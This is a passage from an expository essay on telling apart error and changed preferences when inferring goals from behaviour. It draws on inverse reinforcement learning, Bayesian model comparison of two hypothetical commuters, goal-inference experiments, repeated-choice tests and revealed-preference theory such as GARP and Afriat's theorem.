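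But the failure suggests only that at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong. A smaller fall, from 88% to 73%, could come from a lower β instead of a weaker preference. A fall to 12% can't, since β is never negative, but it could still come from her learning that B is quicker, or from a nursery run that the observer left out of the state. So the misfit is evidence of a changed objective only if the observer has independent reasons to trust the assumptions about her planning, her knowledge and the state. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the observer can't get those reasons from her behaviour alone.

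### One reward in several worlds

The rerouted road suggests a way to remove the ambiguity in v without an end date. Once both roads end in the same district, the destination no longer affects the commuter's choice, so her choices show how much she likes each drive. Her choices before the rerouting then show how much more she values one district than the other.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. They consider two agents with the same reward in environments with different transition probabilities, or with different discount factors. Writing the formula once for each agent and subtracting removes the reward:

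$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s') - v(s) + \tilde v(s).$$

The symbols with a tilde belong to the second agent. There are nk equations for 2n unknown values. If the environments differ enough, either the equations determine the reward up to a constant or no shared reward fits both agents.

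Observing behaviour under two discount factors can help because an impatient agent's choices mostly show what it enjoys now, while a patient agent's choices also show where it wants to end up. In practice, the observer would need two people who want the same things but differ in patience. That still wouldn't help with the commuter who alternates between home and work, since her actions don't affect where she will be next.

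The two environments can also be the same town before and after the council reroutes the road. The observer then has to assume that the commuter's reward stayed the same between the two periods. If she also came to like B less in that time, the observer would infer from her new choices that she had never liked the drive and had valued only the district it led to.

An observer can learn more about an agent's reward in some environments than in others. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose which environment to watch the agent in next. This is useful in a robotics laboratory, for instance, where changing an object's friction or mass is easy but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. They assume that the agent's reward is a fixed weighted sum of known features and that the observer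 knows β.

Their method first cycles through all the environments until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose demonstrations would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. For a single choice between two roads, the information about the size of the preference is proportional to π(A)π(B), the product of the probabilities of taking each road. A fork where the commuter takes B 99% of the time gives about 1/25 as much information per trip as one where she takes each road equally often.

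Villin and colleagues measure error as the reward an agent loses by using the inferred reward instead of the true one, in the environment where that loss is greatest. They prove that after n rounds the loss is roughly proportional to 1/n, and that this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

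Choosing environments one after another has a drawback when the objective might change, because each new environment also comes at a later date. The initial cycling could help if it returns to the same environment several times. If the reward and the planner are fixed, the person should behave the same way on each visit, so a difference between visits would suggest that the reward or the planner had changed.

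### A lasting preference plus a known daily reward

Part of the reward can change every day, as long as the observer knows how it changes. Amin, Jiang and Singh rely on this in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the setting described earlier in which a system acts for a person and receives a demonstration whenever it surprises her. Her reward in each task is the sum of a lasting part, unknown to the system, and a known part specific to the task.

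Suppose a commuter has a lasting preference for road A over road B, worth g in tolls, and the council charges a different toll on A each day. If she always chooses optimally, she takes A when the toll is below g and B when it is above. If she pays a toll of 1 but avoids a toll of 2, then g is between 1 and 2. A toll of 1.5 would halve that range, and ten tolls chosen this way would narrow it about a thousandfold.

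This also fixes the units of the reward, because the observer knows the toll in the same units as g. Ordinary choices by an optimal agent can't fix them. If the toll on A applies every second day, it could also explain the alternator without any error or change in his lasting preference. But the observer has to know the daily part. If the observer may choose it after seeing the behaviour, it can explain any choice, as a freely varying reward can.

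### Rewards fixed between changes

When the observer doesn't know how the reward changes, it helps to assume that it changes rarely or in only a few ways. For the 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps, such assumptions greatly reduce the number of unknowns:

| Assumption about the reward | Numbers to find |
|---|---|
| One fixed reward | 125 |
| Two shared reward maps with weights that vary over time | 350 |
| Six regimes with a fixed reward in each | 750, plus five dates if unknown |
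| Free to change at every step | 6,250 |

The policies give 5,000 numbers, so only the last assumption must leave some unknowns undetermined. The others may still leave some ambiguity, as the example of the commuter between home and work showed for a fixed reward.

The inference is easiest if the observer already knows when the reward changes, as in the snake example of Zhu and colleagues. Their method requires the snake's actions to be optimal only in the states the snake visits in each segment. The record had 2,022 actions and 48 changes in the reward's location. The method found the correct location in every segment and matched 94% of the snake's actions, taking less than half a second of computing time in total.

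But the dates revealed much of the answer. The reward moved whenever the snake reached it, so an observer could have found the rewarded cell by looking at where the snake was when each completed segment ended. The example is therefore a weak test of finding rewards that the dates don't reveal.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* treats the harder case, where the times of the reward switches are unknown. Given the policy at every step, its algorithm finds a sequence of rewards that fits the policy exactly with the fewest switches. It starts at the last step and uses binary search to find how far back a single reward can fit, solving a set of linear equations at each check. Where that reward stops fitting, the algorithm marks a switch and starts again with a new one.

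Extending each regime as far back as possible can't lead to extra switches, because a fixed reward that fits a stretch of time also fits any part of it. Nor does it matter which reward the algorithm has already chosen for the later steps. If that choice changes the value of what comes next by d(s), adding d(s) − γΣP(s′|s,a)d(s′) to the reward at every step of the earlier stretch compensates exactly. (The paper's own proof adjusts the reward only at the end of the stretch, so the reward would no longer be fixed, but adjusting every step repairs the proof.)

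The minimum number of switches is therefore certain if the policies and the planner are right, but the dates of the switches may not be. The algorithm puts each switch at the earliest date that a solution with the fewest switches allows, and later dates may fit equally well. It also assumes that the agent foresees its changes in reward. If the agent doesn't, some fixed reward still fits each regime, so the algorithm never needs more switches than happened. But the rewards it returns may be wrong, because it may treat the agent as having planned for wants that the agent didn't expect to have.

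The paper reports tests of the algorithm on the 5 × 5 grid with five switches at random times over 50 steps. Given the exact policies, the algorithm found every switch. When it had to estimate the policies from demonstrations, it produced the results below, which are averages over ten sets of rewards. An agreement of 1 means it divided the record exactly right, and random labelling would score 0 on average.

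| Demonstrations | Switches found, out of 5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The algorithm needs so many demonstrations because it estimates a separate policy for every step. Even 8 million demonstrations give an average of 320,000 visits to each cell at each step. To avoid false alarms, the algorithm adds a switch only when no fixed reward fits within a margin of error, so it finds fewer switches with less data. Finding few switches can therefore mean either that the reward was stable or that there was too little evidence.

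The commuters are an extreme case because each makes only one choice a morning. At the paper's confidence level of 99.99%, the margin is then wider than the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1, so even the switcher's record wouldn't show a switch. The switching models fitted to mice need far less data because they combine all the steps within a regime, but to do so they have to assume in advance how regimes follow one another.

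The same paper also considers rewards that change constantly but are always combinations of the same few maps, as in the drift model fitted to mice. With K shared maps, the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step has a rank of at most K. The observer can therefore look for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the policies, without knowing the maps or assuming that their weights follow a random walk. Minimising the rank is hard, so the paper instead minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that can be minimised efficiently.

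In a simulation with one map for home and one for water, this approach recovered both maps more cleanly than Ashwood and colleagues' method did, although their method was given far fewer demonstrations. Different pairs of maps can produce the same rewards, so the paper aligned its recovered maps with the true ones before comparing them. An observer of a real mouse doesn't have the true maps and would have to choose among the possible pairs in some other way.

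The paper also tested whether the inferred rewards could predict behaviour in new environments. In a grid with barriers, the log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour was −1.252 under the low-rank reward and −1.250 under the true one. Ashwood and colleagues' method scored −1.355, and a fixed reward scored −1.324 even though it had the true features. When cells that were hard to leave replaced the barriers, the low-rank reward again came closest to the true one. But these agents had exactly the structure and kind of noise that the low-rank method assumes. A low rank limits how the reward can change, but it does not show whether the agent also makes other kinds of mistake.

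### What survives a false assumption

All these results assume that the observer models the agent's planner correctly. Skalse and Abate work out how far a real agent can depart from the assumed one before the reward inferred from unlimited data is wrong. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

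| Observer's model of the agent | Departures that keep the optimal policies | Departures that keep the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any noise that makes exactly the best actions the most probable | A different β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | A different weight on the bonus, and some others that are hard to describe simply | A different weight on the bonus |
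| Optimal | None | None |

For the Boltzmann model, the condition in the middle column is both necessary and sufficient. The observer can be wrong about how the probability of a mistake falls as the mistake gets worse, as long as the best actions remain the most probable in every state. If a misleading sign makes a commuter take the worse road on most days, the condition fails and the inferred reward favours that road.

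Mistakes about the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose the observer assumes γ′ when the true factor is γ, and the inferred reward includes the shaping term v(s) − γ′v(s′). All the v terms after the first cancel along any path if γ′ = γ, but otherwise each later visit to a state s adds a bonus of (γ − γ′)v(s). If γ = 0.9, γ′ = 0.5 and v(s) = 10, the bonus is 4 per visit. Since the behaviour doesn't determine v, this could make almost any state look attractive.

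Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model whose predictions don't change under reward shaping can't guarantee the right optimal policies when the discount factor is wrong, except in worlds where actions don't affect what happens next. A similar result holds for wrong transition probabilities. They find the discount factor result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Both theorems are about getting exactly the right optimal policies, so they don't show how much harm a small mistake does.

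Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, take up that question with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. The fork shows how this can happen when a commuter is nearly indifferent. The inferred reward favours A if she takes A 51% of the time, but B if she takes A 49% of the time. Because the distance ignores the size of the preference, these two rewards are 1 apart, the maximum. The commuter would lose little from this mistake because she barely cares which road she takes, but the observer would still be wrong about which one she prefers.

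Both papers assume a time-invariant policy, so they don't directly cover an objective that changes. But an observer who wrongly assumes a fixed reward and ignores the order of the choices treats a mixture of policies as one policy. Suppose a commuter takes A 88% of the time for fifteen mornings, changes her mind, and takes B 88% of the time for the next five. Her expected share of A over the twenty mornings is 69%, so with β = 2 the observer infers that A is better by 0.40, when she now prefers B by 1. The action she took most often is no longer the best one for her, so the Boltzmann model's tolerance for the wrong kind of noise doesn't prevent this error.

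Wrongly inferring that a preference has changed can do less damage when the person's most common choice stays the same. If a commuter's share of trips on road A falls from 88% to 73% because she has become less careful, an observer who keeps β at 2 will wrongly conclude that her preference for A is half as strong, but will still know which road she prefers. If her most common choice reverses, an observer who mistakes a real change of mind for a run of slips, or a run of slips for a change of mind, will rank the wrong road first.

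## Weighing error against change on the same behaviour

An observer who has specified two definite explanations can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly a record of behaviour supports one over the other, although behaviour alone can't settle which of all possible explanations is right. The two commuters make a good test because they took each road equally often and differ only in the order in which they took them.

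### Two models of the commuters

In the coin model, the commuter takes each road with probability ½ every morning, whatever happened the day before. Her objective is fixed, and either she is indifferent between the roads or she chooses so carelessly (β = 0) that her preference has no effect. In the one-switch model, she takes the road she prefers with probability 0.9, and her preference reverses exactly once. The reversal can fall in any of the 19 gaps between mornings and go in either direction, which makes 38 versions that the observer treats as equally likely in advance.

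In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{switch}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{coin}\mid\text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{switch})}{P(\text{coin})} \times \frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{switch})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{coin})}.$$

The record contributes the last ratio, called the Bayes factor. The coin model gives every record of twenty mornings the same probability, (½)²⁰ ≈ 9.54 × 10⁻⁷. Under each version of the switch model, a record in which m trips match the commuter's preference at the time has probability 0.9^m × 0.1^(20−m). The record's probability under the switch model as a whole is the average over its 38 versions.

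For the switcher, the best version goes from A to B after the tenth morning. All twenty trips match, so the probability is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122. Moving the reversal by one morning in either direction turns one match into a mismatch, which divides the probability by 9. The versions that go from B to A match at most nine trips and add practically nothing. The average is therefore

$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{38}\Big(1 + \frac{2}{9} + \frac{2}{81} + \dots\Big) \approx \frac{0.122 \times 1.25}{38} \approx 0.0040.$$

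Dividing by 9.54 × 10⁻⁷ gives a Bayes factor of about 4,200 in favour of a switch.

The alternator never matches any version well. Ten of the 38 versions match eleven of his trips, eighteen match ten and ten match nine:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9^{11}\, 0.1^{9} + 18 \times 0.9^{10}\, 0.1^{10} + 10 \times 0.9^{9}\, 0.1^{11}}{38} \approx 1.00 \times 10^{-10}.$$

His record favours the coin model by about 9,500 to 1.

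Averaging over the versions penalises the switch model for its flexibility. If the observer had picked the date and direction that best fit the switcher's record and scored only that version, the Bayes factor would have been about 127,000. The average is 30 times lower because most of the 38 versions fit badly. The observer needs no separate penalty for complexity. A model's probabilities for all possible records must sum to 1, so a model that can fit many kinds of record gives each less probability.

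The extreme case is a model in which the preference can change freely every morning. As shown earlier, this model can fit any record but predicts no better than the coin.

### How much the verdict depends on the assumptions

The figure of 0.9 was arbitrary, and changing it has very different effects on the two commuters:

| Probability of taking the preferred road | Switcher: odds for one switch | Alternator: odds for the coin |
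|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 55 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 530 to 1 | 54 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 4,200 to 1 | 9,500 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 11,000 to 1 | 3 million to 1 |
| Unknown, any value from 0.5 to 1 equally likely | 2,900 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

The conclusion about the switcher is fairly robust. But the 9,500 to 1 ratio for the alternator comes mostly from assuming that a commuter with a preference follows it 90% of the time, which the alternator plainly doesn't. If the observer treats the strength of the preference as unknown, the alternator's record is only weak evidence against a switch.

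Holding the fixed chooser to exactly 50–50 may also seem unfair when the switch model can have a preference of unknown strength. If the fixed chooser can instead take A with any probability from 0 to 1, all equally likely, the switcher's record favours a switch by about 10,800 to 1. The alternator's record favours a switch by 20 to 19, which is almost no evidence either way.

The probability of a change also depends on the observer's prior. If the observer thinks that one commuter in a hundred changes her preference within twenty mornings, the switcher's record raises the probability of a change to 98% (at 0.9). With a prior of one in a thousand, it rises to 81%, and with one in ten thousand, to only 30%. An observer with that last prior can see ten trips on A followed by ten on B and still reasonably think a coincidence more likely than a change.

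A Bayes factor compares only the models that the observer thought of. The first comparison favoured the coin only because the other model fitted the alternator's record even worse. Strict alternation is too regular for independent noise, since a fair coin would change road at all 19 opportunities in only about one in 524,000 records. If the observer adds a model in which the commuter switches roads each day with probability 0.9, the record favours that model over the coin by about 71,000 to 1.

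The model that fits both records worst is the usual one of error, in which a person has a clear preference and occasionally slips. If a commuter always prefers A and takes it 90% of the time, the probability of either record is 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, about 27,000 times lower than under the coin model. Neither commuter is therefore a good example of error, if error means independent slips from a strong preference.

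### How people interpret a detour

People often make this kind of comparison without calculating anything. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking down the street, then suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically on the way to a single destination. Or she may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and moved on to the next thing.

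They turned these explanations into models and added a simple rule of thumb:

- M1: the agent has one goal throughout, and detours are noise.
- M2: the agent's goal can change after any step, with probability q.
- M3: with probability κ, the agent has a subgoal that it must visit on the way to its final goal.
- H: the agent's goal is probably whatever its latest move took it towards.

All four models use the Boltzmann rule with a parameter β. H is the special case of M2 in which the agent may pick any goal afresh after every step, so its earlier moves are not evidence about its current goal.

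Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, set out how an observer using the changing-goal model updates at each step. With k possible goals, the agent keeps its goal with probability 1 − q and moves to each of the others with probability q/(k − 1). If g_t is the goal at time t and s_t the position, then

$$P(g_t \mid s_{1:t+1}) \propto P(s_{t+1}\mid g_t, s_t)\sum_{g_{t-1}} P(g_t\mid g_{t-1})\,P(g_{t-1}\mid s_{1:t}).$$

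Suppose an observer gives goals A, B and C probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, and the agent then takes a step that is five times as likely if its goal is B as if it is A or C. If the observer assumes the goal cannot change (q = 0), the probability of B rises only to 17%. With q = 0.25, it rises to 47%, because the observer first moves some probability from A to the other goals. Allowing for a change of goal therefore gives old evidence less weight. To judge the step in retrospect, the observer also multiplies by the probability of the later moves given each goal.

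In the first two experiments of 2009, small circles moved through a 17 × 9 grid with three goals marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some versions it had a gap. Baker and colleagues told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens that could pass through gaps but not walls. In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's subject pool saw 99 partial paths. Whenever an animation paused, they picked the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it.

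One alien went round the wall even though the gap would have been a shortcut to B, and participants then thought it was probably heading for A or C. When it turned towards B, they switched to B at once, but M1 still favoured A because all the earlier steps counted against B. H failed just after the wall, where the alien's latest moves suited A and B equally. H rated the two nearly equal, but participants remembered that the alien had ignored the gap and rated A almost twice as likely as B.

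In the second experiment, another 16 people saw whole paths, each with an earlier point marked, and judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point. M1 and M3 assume one final goal for the whole path, so their predictions had to be the same at every marked point.

The third experiment tested subgoals. Twenty-three people watched an alien travel to a single marked goal from up to four starting points in turn. After each trip, they judged whether the alien would take a direct route from a new starting point or go by way of a particular square. They expected the indirect route when the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through that square, and more strongly when the detour was long. They didn't expect it when a wall had forced the detour, or when the earlier paths had no square in common.

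The figures below are correlations between each model and the average human judgement, using cross-validation so that the more flexible models gain no unfair advantage:

| Model | Explanation of a detour | Goal now | Goal in retrospect | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Noise around one goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2 | Changed goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3 | Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
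| H | Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

M2 and H needed an extension to predict new routes. They treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so they predicted more arbitrary changes, whereas people who had seen the same detour four times expected a fifth. This is the strongest result in favour of subgoals, and having a subgoal isn't a change of objective. An alien that always stops at the same square on its way home has one objective, as does the alternator with a daughter at nursery.

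The evidence for M2 in the first experiment is weaker than the ranking suggests. All four models gave similar answers for most paths, and the gap between 0.97 and 0.96 came from a few moments when the latest moves were ambiguous. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had concluded from an almost identical experiment that only M1 was ruled out. Retrospective judgements separate changing goals from a single goal much more clearly, but asking about the goal at an earlier point may itself suggest that it was different then. Consistent with this, M2 matched people best with β = 2 and q = 0.25 in the first experiment, but with β = 0.5 and q = 0.65 in the second, although the paths were the same. People don't seem to have one fixed view of how often agents err or change their minds. Baker and colleagues mention the retrospective question as a possible influence, along with new instructions saying that scientists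 weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go.

### Whether people were right about the aliens

These correlations measure how people attribute goals, but not whether they do it correctly, because the aliens had no real goals. Baker and colleagues generated each path by choosing one destination, the closest thing the alien had to a goal, and then deciding whether it would go round the wall or through the gap. The alien that went round the wall and then turned to B was therefore taking an inefficient route to B all along, though participants first thought it wanted something else.

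That doesn't make their inference unreasonable. Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable each model made the paths, the same comparison as for the commuters. In the first experiment, the log probabilities were −641.9 for M2, −651.6 for M3, −773.6 for M1 and −778.5 for H. If these are natural logarithms, the paths were about 16,000 times more probable under changing goals than under subgoals, and the ratio to noise was far larger. In the third experiment, the subgoal model made the paths much more probable than the other models did. In all three experiments, the model that best explained the behaviour also best matched people's judgements, and Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the type of explanation as well as the particular goal.

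Each path was drawn with one destination, yet a large Bayes factor favoured changing goals. The comparison can go wrong in this way when none of the candidate models includes the right kind of error. M1 allows only independent noise, and all the models assume that the alien knows the whole maze. An alien that hadn't noticed the gap would go round the wall towards B without any noise or change of goal.

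### Further evidence and how it can mislead

An observer who can collect more data can look for evidence that distinguishes the explanations, most simply by waiting to see what the person does next. Suppose a commuter is known to prefer A and take it 90% of the time, and then starts taking B. Each morning on B is nine times as probable if her preference has reversed as it is if she still prefers A and has made an error. An observer who initially gave a one in a thousand chance that her preference reversed on the first of those mornings should favour a reversal by 6.6 to 1 after four mornings in a row on B.

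Lasting errors also repeat, so if she took B because of a misleading sign, the factor of nine falls to nearly one. Waiting can also make a real change of mind look like an error, because the change may last only a day.

Raising the stakes should make mistakes rarer. With β = 2 and a value gap of 0.5, a commuter takes the worse road 27% of the time, but only 5% of the time if everything at stake triples. Her trips on B should therefore become rarer if they were mistakes and more common if she has come to prefer B. The observer has to scale the whole difference between the roads, because paying her to take A would draw her back to it even if she had changed her mind.

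A drop in trips on B at higher stakes doesn't prove that those trips were mistakes. Passing wants that follow the Gumbel-shock model would produce exactly the same percentages, because a larger steady gap outweighs such wants more often. Systematic mistakes may not become less common at all, since someone who trusts a wrong sign will also trust it on an important morning. The deliberate variation that Agranov and Ortoleva found also barely changed when they multiplied payments by ten.

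#### Choices in other situations

The test suggested earlier for a new concern with speed, checking whether the switcher also takes faster routes on other trips, works only if her preferences are related across situations. Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, found some evidence that people's preferences are related in this way. He used 26 sets of choices by 1,000 American adults about risk, delay, losses and sharing money. He hid a person's choices in one of these areas and had a pretrained model predict them from the rest. Its prediction error was 17% lower than that from guessing the typical answer. The improvement vanished when he shuffled the visible choices between people, so it came from the person's own choices in other areas.

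However, these data compare different people and don't show that one person's preferences shift together over time. A new objective can also affect only a few choices. If the switcher's daughter has started at a school on road B, the switcher may still choose as before at other forks. Tiredness, by contrast, can make the switcher's choices more random everywhere, which an observer might mistake for a broad change in what she wants.

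The observer can also create informative situations instead of waiting for them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that steers people into positions where their next action best distinguishes their possible goals. But the method rules out both possibilities at issue here by assuming that people make no mistakes and don't change task. Handling uninformative or surprising actions would require a different model.

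#### Response times

How long a person takes to choose can help separate a weak preference from carelessness, which choice frequencies can't do. *Time will tell* (2018) uses response times to recover information about preferences that choices alone don't reveal. If the noise is symmetric, response times can even identify preferences between options the person has never chosen between.

The drift-diffusion model, one of those that Agranov and Ortoleva tested, shows why. A person choosing between p and q adds up noisy evidence,

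$$X(t) = X(t-1) + \alpha\,[u(p) - u(q)] + \varepsilon(t),$$

and picks p when the total reaches b or q when it reaches −b. The parameter α sets how well she takes in the difference in value, and b how much evidence she requires. Write δ for the average gain in evidence per step, α[u(p) − u(q)]. In the continuous version of the model, she picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2bδ)) and takes an average time of (b/δ) tanh(bδ).

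Suppose a commuter's share of trips on A falls from 88% to 73%. If her preference for A has halved, δ halves and she should take about 21% longer to decide. If she has instead become less careful and needs half as much evidence before choosing, she should take about 70% less time.

A slower choice still doesn't prove that she cares less about the roads. The model contains only the product of α and the difference in value, so poor concentration that halves α has the same effect as halving the difference in value. The times also have to measure the decision itself. A commuter who chooses her road at breakfast won't hesitate at the fork, however evenly matched the roads are.

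#### Repeating the choice

The most direct test of consistency is to ask someone the same question twice. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) reports that people's repeated choices between risky options agree about 75–85% of the time on average. It names two common sources of disagreement, errors in responding and utility that depends on the person's state. An agreement rate of 80% could occur if people made errors in about 11% of their choices and their preferences never changed, or if they made no errors but had a different preference on a fifth of the repetitions.

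Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, separate the two by repeating questions both within a session and between sessions. They assume that a person's true preferences stay the same during a short session, so two different answers to the same question in one session must include an error. Suppose the error rate is e and doesn't depend on which option the person prefers. Two answers within a session then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). If her true preference differs between two sessions with probability d, one answer from each session will disagree with probability

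$$2e(1-e) + d(1-2e)^2.$$

An app could ask a commuter to choose her road twice each morning, with questions about other journeys in between. If her two answers disagree 18% of the time, her error rate e is 10%. If answers given a month apart disagree 34% of the time, then 0.34 = 0.18 + 0.64d, where d is the probability that her preference differs between those dates, so d is 25%. The twenty trips on record can't be used for this calculation because each commuter chose only once a morning.

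Their full model lets true preferences drift from session to session through a Markov process, and lets error rates differ between questions. Earlier experiments they cite found fewer reversals between sessions close together in time than between those further apart. Independent errors at a constant rate can't explain this, so something about the person must persist. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the assumptions of the analysis, and report that the analysis is robust to certain violations.

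The method depends on treating a reversal within a session as an error. It would count most of the students who deliberately varied their answers in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment as making mistakes. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* challenges the importance of such deliberate mixing and attributes most mixtures in a new experiment to stochastic choice. But if some people do mix on purpose, the method overestimates their errors. It underestimates errors when people remember a mistaken first answer and repeat it. Spacing the questions out reduces this problem but leaves more time for preferences to change. Among Agranov and Ortoleva's students, 23% varied their answers only when the repetitions were far apart, a pattern that fits both changing preferences and mistakes.

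#### Asking the agent

People can often say what they are trying to do, and researchers can record this as they act instead of relying on their memory afterwards. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) uses this method with people playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games whose rules players must work out. The researchers used the players' spoken thoughts to label stretches of play as pursuing a goal, gathering information or both. They also distinguished between false beliefs about how a game works, plans that failed to achieve a goal, and actions that differed from what the player intended.

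Spoken thoughts can reveal that an apparently pointless move was a deliberate test of a rule. To identify mistakes, the researchers also used the game's source code and a record of what each action did, which let them check a player's beliefs against the facts. An observer of the commuters can check beliefs about travel times in the same way, but has no equivalent way to check what the commuters want.

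People's answers also depend on how the observer asks. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices between a risky and a safe option with the values people put on the risky one. Across 424 experiments in which the same subjects did both, 80 to 90% of the results were consistent with stable preferences plus noise. But when the researchers used a subject's own stated valuation to predict her choices, the results often looked inconsistent with stable preferences. A group's preferences can therefore look stable even when one person's answers to the two kinds of question are inconsistent.

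#### A mistake that passes most of the tests

The hardest error to detect is a lasting false belief. Suppose the switcher moved to B because she wrongly thinks it is quicker. The evidence would then come out as follows:

| Test | Occasional slips from A | False belief that B is quicker | New liking for B's scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Mostly A | Stays on B | Stays on B |
| Raise the stakes | Fewer trips on B | More trips on B | More trips on B |
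| Watch other forks | No change | No change | More scenic routes |
| Repeat the question | Answers sometimes differ | Answers agree | Answers agree |
| Ask which road she prefers | A | B | B |
| Show her the travel times | Little change | Returns to A | Stays on B |

Four of the tests can't distinguish the false belief from the new preference. They rule out only occasional slips, but an observer who multiplied their Bayes factors would become very confident of having ruled out error altogether. Watching her choices at other forks and correcting her belief are more useful. But if she stays on B after seeing the travel times, she may not believe them.

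## Testing for stable preferences in consumer choice

To compare the two commuters with Bayesian methods, the observer had to assume figures such as how often a commuter takes the road she prefers. Economists can test whether a shopper has one stable preference without assuming such figures or choosing a formula for her utility (their word for reward). They can do this by comparing what she buys as prices change. If she buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she shows that she likes the first at least as much, and her later purchases at other prices may contradict this.

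### Two baskets that contradict each other

A shopper spends 5 on tea and coffee in each of two weeks:

| Week | Price of tea, coffee | Packets of tea, coffee | Cost of her basket | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 5 | 4 |

In the first week she could have bought the second basket and had 1 left over, so she must like the first basket better. By the same reasoning, her purchase in the second week shows that she likes the second basket better.

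The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which *It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) uses to classify shoppers. Let p_t be the prices at time t and x_t the basket bought. The shopper directly reveals that she prefers x_t to x_s if p_t·x_t ≥ p_t·x_s, and she can also reveal a preference indirectly, through a chain of such comparisons. GARP requires that if she has revealed a preference for x_s over x_t, then p_t·x_t ≤ p_t·x_s, so she never pays more for the less preferred basket than the preferred one would have cost at the same prices.

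Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a stable preference requires nothing more than this. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, set out his theorem, which makes three statements about a finite record equivalent:

- Some utility function that rises with the amounts bought makes every basket the best the shopper could afford.
- The record satisfies GARP.
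- There are numbers u_t and λ_t > 0 such that, for all s and t,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t).$$

Here u_t is the utility of basket x_t, and λ_t is the utility of one more unit of money at time t. Under the inequality, another basket can be better than x_t by at most the utility of the extra money it would have cost. For the two weeks above, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both are positive.

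When the inequalities do have a solution, the observer can use it to build a utility function that fits:

$$u(x) = \min_t \{u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x - x_t)\}.$$

The requirement that more is better excludes a constant utility, the counterpart of the constant reward that fits any behaviour in IRL.

Passing the test can be weak evidence of a stable preference. If the shopper split her 5 at random each week, she would fail only one time in nine, because each basket would have to lie on the third of its budget line that she could also have afforded in the other week. If her income had doubled or tripled between the weeks, the budget lines might not cross, which would make it impossible for her to fail.

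### The violation as error

If the shopper's preference was stable, she wasted money, and Afriat's efficiency index measures how much. The index is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear when the observer counts x_t as preferred to x_s only if e times the cost of x_t is at least the cost of x_s. Here the contradiction remains while 5e is greater than 4, so the index is 0.8, and she may have wasted up to a fifth of her budget.

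One utility function that fits this account is the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is tea and x₂ is coffee. Both baskets give her a utility of 4. She paid 5 for it each week, when she could have had it for 4. Under any stable utility function, she wastes at least a fifth of her spending in at least one of the weeks. This is because she must like one basket at least as much as the other, and she could have bought that basket for 4 in the week when she paid 5 for the other one.

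### The violation as a change of taste

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, assume instead that the shopper wastes nothing but that her taste for one good changes. Her utility at time t is v(x) + α_t z, where v is a fixed base utility, z is the amount of the good in question and α_t is the shift in its marginal utility, the utility of one more packet. If c_t is the good's price, Afriat's inequalities become

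$$v_s - v_t + \alpha_t(z_s - z_t) \le \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t), \qquad \alpha_t \le \lambda_t c_t.$$

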